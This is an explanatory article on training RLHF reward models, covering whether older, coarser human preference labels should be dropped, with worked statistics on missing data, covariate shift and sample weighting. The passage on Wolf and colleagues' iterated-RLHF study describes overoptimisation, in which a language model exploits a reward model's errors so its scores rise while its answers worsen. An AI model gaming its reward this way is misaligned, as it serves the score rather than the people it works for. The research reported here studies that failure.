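# Discarding Older, Coarser Human Feedback When Training Reward Models

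## How reward models learn from human feedback of different detail

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's output a numerical score that estimates how favourably people would judge it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train reward models on people's judgements of earlier outputs. Later in training, they use the scores in place of human judgements because there are far too many outputs for people to grade.

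Reward models are trained as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they have the language model write answers, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A systematic error in the reward model can therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour.

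Many early collections of human feedback recorded little more than which of two answers someone preferred. Newer ones often add how strong the preference was, scores for separate qualities, or a written critique. A developer who has both kinds of data may be tempted to train only on the more detailed kind. Whether leaving out the older data biases the reward model or only makes it less precise depends on what the older items contained and why they lack the newer labels.

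### From choices to scores

Comparisons became the standard training data for reward models because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describe the reward model as an estimate of a "latent utility", a quality that can be inferred only from people's choices. They illustrate it with an item from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. In it, a user asks whether the system knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The person judging preferred GPT-4's answer.

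To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

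loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that someone prefers B is σ(1), about 0.73. The annotator chose B, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. It would have been about 1.31 had the annotator chosen A. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which here means widening the gap. At a difference of 3, the predicted chance is 0.95 and the loss is only 0.05. If people disagree, the gap stays finite. When 73 of 100 annotators choose B, the average loss is lowest at a difference of almost exactly 1. Training can therefore produce numerical scores from choices alone if there are enough of them.

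Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. In practice they then train the whole network. Liu and colleagues point out that training only the new layer would reduce the task to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

Adding 10 to both scores in the example would not change the loss, because the difference stays at 1. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, so Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first answer is better.

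### One pair of answers under each kind of label

Feedback on the two answers about South Africa can range from a single click to a rewritten text. The labels below are invented for illustration, except for the choice of B over A.

One user might click thumbs-down on answer A and another might click thumbs-up on answer B, without either seeing the other answer. Developers can use such labels to train a classifier that predicts the chance of a positive reaction to a single answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, coding an answer as 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Most zeros in such data mean only that the user didn't react, which is much weaker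 evidence of dislike than a thumbs-down.

**Pairwise choice.** One annotator sees both answers and picks B. This is the label that the Bradley–Terry loss needs.

**Graded preference.** The annotator also records how much better B is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators chose among three strengths in each direction or marked that neither answer was valid. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste between answers that are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. "Better" covers, among other cases, two correct answers of which one is clearer. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct, so B would be much better than A. The annotators also justified each choice in writing. Lambert reports that even where such grades exist, the most common practice is to reduce them to plain choices before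 training.

**Attribute scores.** The annotator rates each answer separately on several qualities. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each scored from 0 to 4. Answer A might get 0 for correctness but 4 for coherence, since an answer with a wrong name can still be coherent. Answer B might get 4 for both. The reward model has five outputs, and training minimises the squared error between the predicted and recorded scores.

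With **marked passages**, the annotator highlights the words that are wrong. This adds almost nothing for a two-word answer but can matter a good deal for one of several thousand words, because a low correctness score doesn't show where the mistake is, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *HelpSteer3*.

**Critiques.** For the same dataset, annotators wrote 50 to 250 words on each answer, starting with a set phrase that rated it at one of five levels, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". An annotator critiquing answer A would write that it is not helpful, that Zuma left office in 2018 and that Ramaphosa succeeded him.

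**Edits.** Other annotators then revised answers based on the critiques. If most critics had found B "mostly helpful", an editor might cut its closing caveat. Answer A would not be edited, because the team left out answers that most critics rated not helpful, which needed rewriting from scratch. The team also left out answers rated perfectly helpful.

### Which detailed labels contain the simpler ones

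A graded preference, such as "much better" or "slightly better", includes the pairwise choice. A developer who switches from pairwise choices to graded preferences can therefore remove the grade from every new label and train on the old and new data together.

Averaging can hide which response most annotators preferred. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues took the three most similar judgements of each pair, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. If two annotators slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, their scores of −1, −1 and 1 average to a number that rounds to 0, which means no preference despite the two-to-one majority. Pairs with an overall preference of 0 made up 22% of the samples, and the team excluded them from training. Recovering the annotators' choices requires the individual judgements as well as the published average.

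Attribute scores may not determine which answer people prefer overall. If answer A had been only "Cyril Ramaphosa", both answers could earn full marks for correctness and helpfulness, yet some people might prefer A for its brevity and others might prefer the second answer for its caution. The pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference* have both attribute scores and preference labels, and among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. The five scores also come with no rule for combining them, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give a point of coherence relative to a point of brevity.

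Whether written feedback shows which of two answers is better depends on what the annotator was asked to write. In most *HelpSteer2-Preference* justifications, annotators state which answer is better, but in 7.6% they do not, and in some of those they call the answers equal although the form had no such option. When annotators critique each answer separately, as in *HelpSteer3*, the answers tie if both critiques open with the same grade. An edit implies a comparison only between the edited answer and its own original, so it does not show which of the two original answers is better.

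Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are not a coarser form of graded preferences, because they record whether an answer is good rather than which of two answers is better. Even a finely graded preference for B does not show whether B is any good. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. A company that replaces thumbs with graded preferences therefore cannot reconstruct the old labels from the new ones, as it could if the old labels were pairwise choices.

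### What changes along with the label

In real collections, newer, more detailed feedback seldom differs from older, coarser feedback in label format alone. The prompts, the models that wrote the answers, the annotators and their instructions tend to change over time too. These changes are unusually well documented for NVIDIA's three HelpSteer releases.

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
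|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Attribute scores | Attribute scores; graded preferences with justifications, released later | Graded preferences with short justifications |
| Prompts | Business tasks with long documents attached | Over 95% from ShareGPT, where users share ChatGPT conversations | ShareGPT and WildChat, a larger and more recent collection; adds code and 13 languages besides English |
| Writers of the answers | One NVIDIA model | Three generations of NVIDIA models, one outside model, some people | 17 models from several companies |
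| Average answer length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters | 1,695 characters |
| Annotators | 200 | About 1,000, all in the US | Over 6,400, in 77 countries and regions |
| Judgements per item | 1 | At least 3 in most cases | 3 to 5 |

The preference scale stayed the same between the last two releases, but the distribution of labels changed. In HelpSteer2, the most common preference was a tie or near-tie. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found two peaks in their general, science and code data, at "better" in either direction, while their multilingual data kept the older single peak. They suggest two possible causes. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the two-peaked subsets, might have trained them to judge more firmly, or the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, might have been easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI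 also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, whose preferences have a single peak, and the two-peaked code prompts also came from ShareGPT. The published figures cannot separate the causes because so many things changed at once.

Some of this bundling follows from how developers work. Lambert explains that they generally collect preferences on answers from their current family of models, because different models write differently. New labels therefore tend to be on new models' answers. Labeling instructions also change. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta built its social chatbots with pairwise rankings, structured questions, rewrites and user reactions. The team revised the structured questions in response to user feedback, new product features such as image generation, and new failures. It kept two questions throughout, on whether the answer was a needless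 refusal and whether it was a repetitive template.

The age of feedback can matter even when nothing else about it differs. Until February 2018, "Jacob Zuma" was the correct answer to the question about South Africa's president, and a careful annotator would have preferred it.

### Recent-only training and the classes of missing data

Recent-only training means fitting the reward model only to items that have detailed labels. Statisticians call this complete-case analysis. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) defines it as using only the individuals who have complete information on every variable in the analysis. For a reward model, an "individual" is a prompt with its answers and whatever else the developer recorded about them. An old item has a coarse label but no detailed one, so recent-only training discards the whole item, including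 the coarse label.

The effect of discarding coarser feedback depends largely on why the detailed label is missing. Here X is everything recorded about an item, Y is the detailed judgement that an annotator gave or would have given, and R = 1 if the detailed label exists. Statisticians distinguish three classes of missing data by what the probability of R = 1 depends on.

Labels are **missing completely at random** when every item's label is equally likely to be missing, whatever X and Y are. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a survey that asks teenagers about cannabis, in which random printer errors drop the question from some forms. The equivalent for feedback is randomly choosing one pair in ten for detailed annotation.

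Labels are **missing at random** when the probability that a label is missing may depend on X but, given X, does not depend on Y. The name misleads many people because the missing values can differ systematically from the observed ones. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain this with blood pressure in medical records. In their simulation, young patients without heart disease average 110 mmHg, and 80% of them have no reading. Elderly patients with heart disease average 135 mmHg, and only 10% of them have no reading. The missing readings are therefore lower on average than the recorded ones. But among patients with the same age group and disease status, both of which are in the records, missing and recorded readings follow the same distribution.

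Missingness is **informative**, or "missing not at random", when the probability that Y is missing depends on Y even among items with identical X. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body weight, where doctors can see which patients are overweight and are more likely to weigh them and record the result than they are for slimmer patients with the same history. User feedback can easily be missing in this way. If people write critiques mainly when an answer has annoyed them, and nothing else in the data reveals the annoyance, then the answers without critiques are better than those with them in a way that the developer cannot see.

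The class of missing data depends on what the developer kept as well as on what people did. In *HelpSteer3*, whether an answer could receive an edit depended on how helpful the critics had found it. Anyone who has those ratings can treat the missing edits as missing at random, but without the ratings, the gaps are informative.

A developer can use data to rule out the first class, for instance by showing that coding prompts receive detailed labels more often than others. Telling the other two apart from data alone would require the missing judgements, so the developer has to argue for one of them from knowledge of how the labels were produced.

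When the feedback format changes on a fixed date, that date is recorded and fully determines which items have detailed labels, so the missing labels meet the definition of missing at random. But no item from before the change has a detailed label, so missing and recorded values can't be compared within a group, as they were for blood pressure. Any claim about how the earlier annotators would have graded those answers has to rely on the later annotators' labels, which assumes that people's standards did not change in between.

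## What training pipelines keep, what they drop, and what tests of keeping show

Most AI laboratories do not publish what they do with earlier batches of human feedback. The detailed accounts come from Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and Skywork AI and date from 2022 to 2025, so practice may have changed since. In these accounts, developers usually dropped items because the preference was weak, tied or disputed, rather than because the feedback was old or lacked detail.

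### Four documented pipelines

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early chatbot on comparisons by crowdworkers. Crowdworkers could also record how strongly they preferred an answer, but the team used these ratings only as a filter. It dropped every comparison with the weakest available rating and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight.

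Anthropic kept its older batches. Its helpfulness data came in three parts: 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model, 52,000 comparisons of answers that an early reward model had picked from a larger set, and 22,000 comparisons that the team collected over about five weeks from chatbots it retrained roughly weekly. For each retraining, the team trained new reward models on a mixture of the new and existing comparisons. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) likewise retrained on all past data in each of three rounds in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*.

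Meta used older preference data differently at two stages of training its Llama 3 language models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024). In each of six rounds, it trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time. For direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model on preference pairs without using a reward model's scores, it used mainly the latest batches. The team chose these because their answers are most like those of the model in training. That similarity matters less for a reward model, which has to recognise poor answers as well as good ones, and older batches are likely to contain plenty of poor answers.

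Meta's "all the preference data" excluded the weaker preferences. Annotators graded each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and the team used only the top two grades, for both the reward model and DPO. Unlike filtering by date, filtering by strength makes an item's inclusion depend on the judgement itself. Meta did, however, combine items with different levels of detail. For some prompts, annotators also edited the preferred answer to improve it, which gave a ranking of three answers, and Meta trained the reward model on both these rankings and ordinary pairs.

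For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues again excluded ties from reward-model training. They also removed items that any annotator marked as having no valid answer, and items whose three closest judgements differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They criticize the first general-purpose preference datasets, including Anthropic's, for using weak models, simple prompts and limited quality control.

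NVIDIA trained reward models on its new dataset and on older ones separately, so its results do not show what adding the old labels to the new ones would do. HelpSteer2-Preference, an older dataset of roughly 9,000 pairs, still did fairly well. A reward model trained on it picked the better answer in 77.3% of cases on the benchmark RM-Bench and 68.6% on the benchmark JudgeBench. The same starting model scored 77.1% and 69.7% when trained on the general-purpose part of the new dataset, which is about twice as large. NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model on RM-Bench, trained on the multilingual part alone, scored 82.4%, and its best on JudgeBench, trained on the general-purpose, science and code parts together, scored 73.7%.

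For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. For most of the pool, it kept a pair if the recorded choice agreed with reward models trained on checked labels or with language models acting as judges. This filter did not explicitly use a label's age, but it would still reject older labels more often if people's preferences had changed.

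### Latest batch or all batches

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether newer data helped because it was better or only because there was more of it. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three parts. They then trained a chatbot against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the mixed data, so replacing two thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones helped even though the total stayed about the same.

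The experiment had no version trained only on the newest comparisons, so it does not show whether the remaining third of old data helped or hurt. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the team thought their quality probably improved. Some of the gain that the team credits to better answers may therefore come from better crowdworkers.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested training a reward model on only the newest batch of preferences. The paper studies overoptimisation, in which a language model learns to exploit a reward model's errors, so its scores keep rising while the quality of its answers falls. Developers commonly respond by collecting new preferences on the language model's latest answers and retraining the reward model, so they have to decide what to do with the earlier preferences.

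The researchers replaced human annotators with a reward model of 7 billion parameters and treated its judgements as the truth. Each of four rounds had the same steps:

1. The current language model, which had 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The simulated judge chose between them.
3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, learned from the choices.
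4. The language model went back to its initial state and trained against the small reward model for 6,000 steps.

The judge then scored the result on 2,000 instructions not used in training. The researchers plotted these scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those of the initial model. Overoptimisation tends to appear as this distance grows. The researchers compared three rules for choosing the small reward model's training data.

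| Rule | Pairs used in round four | Where they come from | Judge's scores after round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 1,000 | Round four | Slightly below sampling |
| Sample to constant size | 1,000 | All four rounds equally | Slightly above latest batch only |
| Concatenate all | 4,000 | All four rounds | Highest, most clearly at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |

All three rules prevented the worst failure, a collapse in the judge's scores. After one round, the scores turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by round four they stayed positive under every rule. The ranking of the rules was already visible in round two.

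Comparing the three rules separates the effect of data volume from that of age. Concatenation uses four times as many pairs as sampling, drawn from the same four rounds, and the gap between their results was substantial. Sampling uses the same number of pairs as latest-only but includes older ones, and the gap between their results was small. This second gap is less certain because Wolf and colleagues had the resources for only four runs of latest-only, against eight of each of the other rules. Keeping old data therefore helped mainly by adding more data, with each old pair worth about as much as a new one.

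That finding depends on conditions that real feedback rarely meets. The judge never changed, so labels from round one were still correct in round four, and each label recorded only which answer the judge preferred. The study therefore does not test preference drift or the value of more detailed labels. It does test whether comparisons of outdated answers remain useful, but under favourable conditions, because the language model restarted from the same state in every round and so began by writing answers much like those in the first batch. If a company moved to a stronger starting model, its new answers would differ more from the old ones.

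The datasets were also tiny by industry standards, but this may matter less than it seems. Bai and colleagues found in Anthropic's data that reward-model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, discarding half the data lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points whether a developer starts with 10,000 comparisons or 200,000, and discarding three quarters lowers it by twice as much. This assumes that the discarded comparisons are as informative as the rest, which advocates of discarding dispute.

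### The case for discarding

As chatbots improve, comparisons between weak answers become less informative about the choices a reward model has to make. Anthropic's final reward model was less accurate when the answers were better. It predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time for the initial model's answers, 70% for answers picked by an early reward model, and 67% for answers from the retrained chatbots. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because they had seen too few good answers.

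This is a strong argument for collecting new comparisons, but it supports dropping old ones only if they do harm, for instance by taking up places in a training set of fixed size, as they did in Anthropic's size-matched experiment. When the training set can grow, as it did under Wolf and colleagues' concatenation rule, a developer can add new comparisons and keep the old ones.

Early feedback may be noisier. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Adding poor labels can also be useless. In Skywork AI's test on an early version of its data, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not beat the initial reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily.

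Those results are weak evidence about old human labels, though, because Liu and colleagues had already moved all the pairs with original human labels into an earlier, smaller stage of the project. The 12 million pairs came from the remainder, and much public preference data of that kind carries labels from language models. The team also found that reversing the recorded choice in discarded pairs and adding them back raised the reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the labels had evidently been wrong, and a developer can sometimes correct a wrong label and keep the pair.

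The conditions in which people judge answers also affect how useful their labels are. Starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check comparable sets of pairs in three ways. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. With notes on what a good answer should contain, the gain was 1.1 points, and with a full protocol that included search engines and other tools, it was 3.2. If a company has given its annotators better tools over the years, its older labels may well be less reliable, and a label's date would be a rough guide to its quality.

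When annotation guidelines change, labels that were accurate under the old guidelines can be misleading under the new ones. NVIDIA asked the annotators of its code pairs to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those pairs scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts. A model trained on science pairs scored 66.7% on the same questions. Wang and colleagues think the difference in criteria may explain the weak result.

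Pooling all the data also carries a risk, because the English and multilingual parts of the new dataset came from different annotator suppliers, with partly different instructions and prompts.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| English parts (general, science, code) | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Both | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The combined model did worse on both benchmarks than either of the separate ones, despite having more data. The two parts of the data seem to have trained the models to treat length differently. The English model picked a short correct answer over a short wrong one in 84.6% of cases, but over a long wrong one in only 59.8%. For the multilingual model, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. All these labels come from a single release, so age cannot explain the conflict, but old and new batches can differ in the same way. Wolf and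 colleagues used the same judge throughout, so their labels could not conflict like this. Their result in favour of concatenation may not carry over to labels that follow different standards.

If a developer keeps all its feedback and trains a new reward model each round, the compute needed for each training run grows in proportion to the number of rounds so far. Over four equal rounds, the reward models process ten batches in total, compared with four if each model trains only on the latest batch. Meta still accepted this expense for six rounds of Llama 3.

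To reduce the training needed to retain lessons from earlier rounds, Wolf and colleagues tried combining the old reward models instead of the old data. Averaging the scores or parameters of the reward models from all rounds brought no significant gain over the newest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, combining the scores came close to matching data concatenation by round four. Combining scores saves training but requires running several reward models at once to score each output.

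### Learning how much each label should count

Between keeping an old label and dropping it lies the option of giving it less weight. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, have a method that learns such weights from data. It needs a large, mixed training pool and a small, trusted target set that represents the judgements the reward model should predict. Each training example i has a weight wᵢ, and the reward model minimises

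w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ,

where each loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. All weights start at 1. After a stretch of training, the method computes how the loss on the target set would change if each weight had been slightly larger. It then updates the weights:

wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ − η × ∂(target loss)/∂wᵢ),

where η sets the size of the step. An example gains weight if counting it more would have improved predictions on the target set, and loses weight if it would have made them worse. The process repeats over several training runs.

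The main pool consisted of 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. For one target, the researchers used comparisons in mathematics, science and code, some labelled by specialists for HelpSteer3 and others based on verified mathematical solutions. They learned the weights on 6,796 of these pairs and tested the reward model on another 6,796. With equal weights, the average test loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 that a model would get by giving every choice a probability of 0.5. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557.

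Driss and colleagues also compared weighting votes with selecting them. They used three established methods to score each vote's likely usefulness, then trained on only the top-scoring share. Test losses were between 0.619 and 0.643 when they kept 90% of the votes, but rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing, when they kept 10%. Weighting all the votes gave a test loss of 0.578 in this comparison.

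Heavy selection had also skewed the data toward pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. These made up 40% of the full pool but 81% of the tenth that one method ranked highest. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to use length as a shortcut, although they did not test this directly. Even a rule designed to pick useful labels can leave a developer who discards old feedback with a badly skewed sample.

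The learned weights did reduce the influence of bad sources. The researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, and the weights of these votes fell as training went on. This undid the damage in almost all of the mixtures. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, relabel the Arena pairs, and its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of these machine labels to 45,000 human votes made the reward model worse when all labels had equal weight, but the combination did best when the weights were learned.

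It is unknown whether the method gave older feedback less weight. The researchers pooled the Arena votes from two public releases and do not report weights by release or date. A developer could find out by pooling dated feedback, using recent judgements as the target set, and comparing the average weights of labels from different periods. The target set does not need to be large. In one experiment, setting aside 250 target pairs to learn the weights and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them.

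Even if old labels received low weights, the cause would be unclear, because outdated answers, careless annotators and changed preferences would all have that effect. The weights can also overfit the target set. With a target set of 3,000 expert-level Arena comparisons, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse. Because the target set determines every weight, an unrepresentative target set would bias the weights across the whole pool. For example, if a developer's only recent detailed labels came from coding prompts, the method would undervalue older feedback on everything else.

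## When leaving out older feedback biases a reward model

Suppose a developer has old items with a coarse label C and recent items with a detailed label F. As before, X stands for the other recorded features, such as the prompt and the answers. The developer wants the reward model with the lowest expected loss in the target population, meaning the prompts, answers, people and period for which the model has to be right. Training only on the recent items instead finds the model with the lowest average loss on those items.

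The two goals coincide if the recent items are a random sample from the target population. If they are not, the mismatch can lie in the items or in the judgements. The probability of meeting an item with features x and judgement f is

p(x, f) = p(x) × p(f | x),

where p(x) describes the mix of prompts and answers, and p(f | x) describes how people judge a given item. A change in the mix is often harmless, while a change in judgements usually is not.

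Bias here means error that remains no matter how many recent labels the developer collects, unlike imprecision, which shrinks as labels accumulate. A method is consistent if the model it produces approaches the best available one for the target as the data grow.

### The same mix of items, judged the same way

If old and recent items have the same mix of prompts and answers, and people judge them by the same standards, training only on recent items is unbiased but less precise. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often annotators prefer the longer of two answers, and has 100,000 old labels and 10,000 new ones that are equally informative about this. The standard error, which measures the typical random error of an estimate, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so dropping the old labels multiplies it by √11, or about 3.3. For a share near 50%, it rises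 from about 0.15 to 0.5 percentage points. To regain the lost precision, the developer would have to collect another 100,000 detailed labels.

Old labels sometimes add little information. As Hughes and colleagues explain, when only the outcome of a regression is missing and nothing else on record stands in for it, the incomplete items contain no information about the regression coefficients, so nothing is lost by dropping them. In old feedback, the coarse label does stand in for the missing detailed one, but how well it does so depends on what the developer wants to estimate. An old choice between two answers is direct evidence about which one people prefer, but much weaker evidence about how they would score an answer's correctness. If each old label contained a tenth as much information as a new one, the 100,000 old labels would contain as much as 10,000 new ones, and dropping them would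 multiply the standard error by only 1.4.

### A different mix of items and a model that can fit them all

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of items with no change in how people judge a given item. Its effect depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true pattern of judgements. If it is, the developer can learn that pattern from any mix that covers all kinds of items, and training only on recent feedback remains consistent.

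Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a strong version of this result. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which is what training with the Bradley–Terry loss does. For a broad class of well-specified models and enough data, they showed that maximum likelihood needs no weights or other corrections, and that no other method can guarantee a much smaller error. The extra loss in the target population is roughly proportional to

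Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here n is the number of training labels. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training data and the target, which measure how precisely each kind of data determines the parameters. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose a model has one coefficient for the effect of length in chat and another for its effect in code, and answers differ in length equally in both. The trace is then the sum over tasks of each task's share of the target divided by its share of the training data. If chat makes up 70% of the target but 20% of recent comparisons, the trace is 0.7/0.2 + 0.3/0.8, or about 3.9. It would be 2 if the training data had the same mix as the target, so the developer needs almost twice as many recent labels as with that mix to reach the same expected error. If chat made up only 1% of recent comparisons, the developer would need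 about 35 times as many. With no chat at all, the trace would be infinite, because the data would contain no information about how length matters in chat.

Old data can fill such gaps. Suppose the developer has 1,000 recent comparisons and adds 9,000 old ones, 90% of which are chat. The trace falls to 2.6 and n rises tenfold, so the expected extra loss drops to about a fifteenth of what it was with recent data alone.

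A reward model has to extrapolate where the recent data are thin. An experiment with language-model reward models gives a sense of how much this can reduce accuracy. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers on several qualities. They created preference labels from a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. They then built training sets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, and tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

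| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The rule behind the labels never changed, so the whole drop comes from the mix of answers. When the two qualities nearly always rise and fall together, few training pairs show which one matters more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the errors to a shortage of informative examples, which more data could in principle fix. The ordinary test accuracy in the middle column barely reflects these errors. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the 0.6 row is realistic. Recent feedback may be especially prone to this problem if current chatbots are usually good at both qualities. Older, weaker chatbots may have produced more answers that were truthful but ignored the instructions,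 or the reverse.

Ge and colleagues' guarantee also requires enough labels to determine all the parameters, but a reward model built from a language model usually has far more parameters than labels. Driss and colleagues study linear regression with more features than examples, and prove that the mix of training data can matter in this setting even when every label is correct. In one of their constructions, training on all the data and then fine-tuning on a small target set leaves an error that does not shrink to zero as the training data grow. They also show that selecting examples to suit the target can steer the model toward the features that matter for it.

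### A different mix and a model that cannot fit it

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true pattern of judgements. Training then finds an approximation that depends on the mix of items in the data. If the true pattern is a curve and the model is a straight line, for example, the line that best fits one range of inputs can fit another poorly. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces this dependence on the data mix to work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000.

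Suppose that an extra unit of length raises people's rating of an answer by 1 in chat and lowers it by 1 in code. The developer's model has a single length coefficient for both. Length differences between the answers average zero and vary equally in chat and code. Least squares, which minimises the squared prediction error, then gives the average of the two effects weighted by the number of comparisons:

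coefficient = (share of chat) × 1 + (share of code) × (−1).

The target population has 70% chat, so the best single coefficient on answer length is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The recent data have 20% chat, which gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A reward model trained on them would favour short answers, even though the target population prefers long ones on balance. Collecting another million recent labels with the same mix would not change that.

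Keeping all the comparisons also biases the coefficient. If 90% of 9,000 old comparisons are chat, adding them to 1,000 recent ones gives 8,300 chat comparisons out of 10,000, and a coefficient of 0.83 − 0.17 = +0.66. The error in the table is the average squared error in the target population, excluding random noise and assuming the length differences have a variance of 1.

| Training data | Share of chat | Length coefficient | Error in the target |
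|---|---|---|---|
| Target mix | 70% | +0.40 | 0.84 |
| Recent only | 20% | −0.60 | 1.84 |
| Old and recent, equal weights | 83% | +0.66 | 0.91 |
| None (length ignored) | – | 0 | 1.00 |

In this example, recent-only training is worse than ignoring length, while pooling comes fairly close to the best result. With other numbers, the order could reverse. If the target were 30% chat, the best coefficient would be −0.4, and recent-only training would come much closer to the best result.

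The same thing happens with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the answers in every pair differ by one unit of length, and people choose according to the same effects of +1 and −1, the fitted coefficient is +0.37 for the target mix, −0.57 for the recent data alone and +0.63 for the pooled data.

To correct the mix, the developer can weight each comparison by its task's share of the target divided by that task's share of the training data. In the pooled data, each chat comparison gets a weight of 0.7/0.83, or 0.84, and each code comparison gets 0.3/0.17, or 1.76. The coefficient is then +0.4. Weighting the recent data alone would also give +0.4 on average, but each chat comparison would need a weight of 3.5. A common rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By that rule, the 1,000 recent comparisons have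 an effective size of only about 390, while the 10,000 pooled comparisons have one of about 8,900. Once the developer weights by task, the old data no longer bias the coefficient, and they greatly improve its precision.

Ge and colleagues confirm that, under misspecification, unweighted maximum likelihood can settle on the wrong answer when the weighted version finds the right one. Their guarantee for weighting requires an upper limit on the weights, so it fails for any kind of item that is common in the target but absent from the training data. They also show that weighting tends to reduce precision when the model is well specified, so developers should not reweight automatically.

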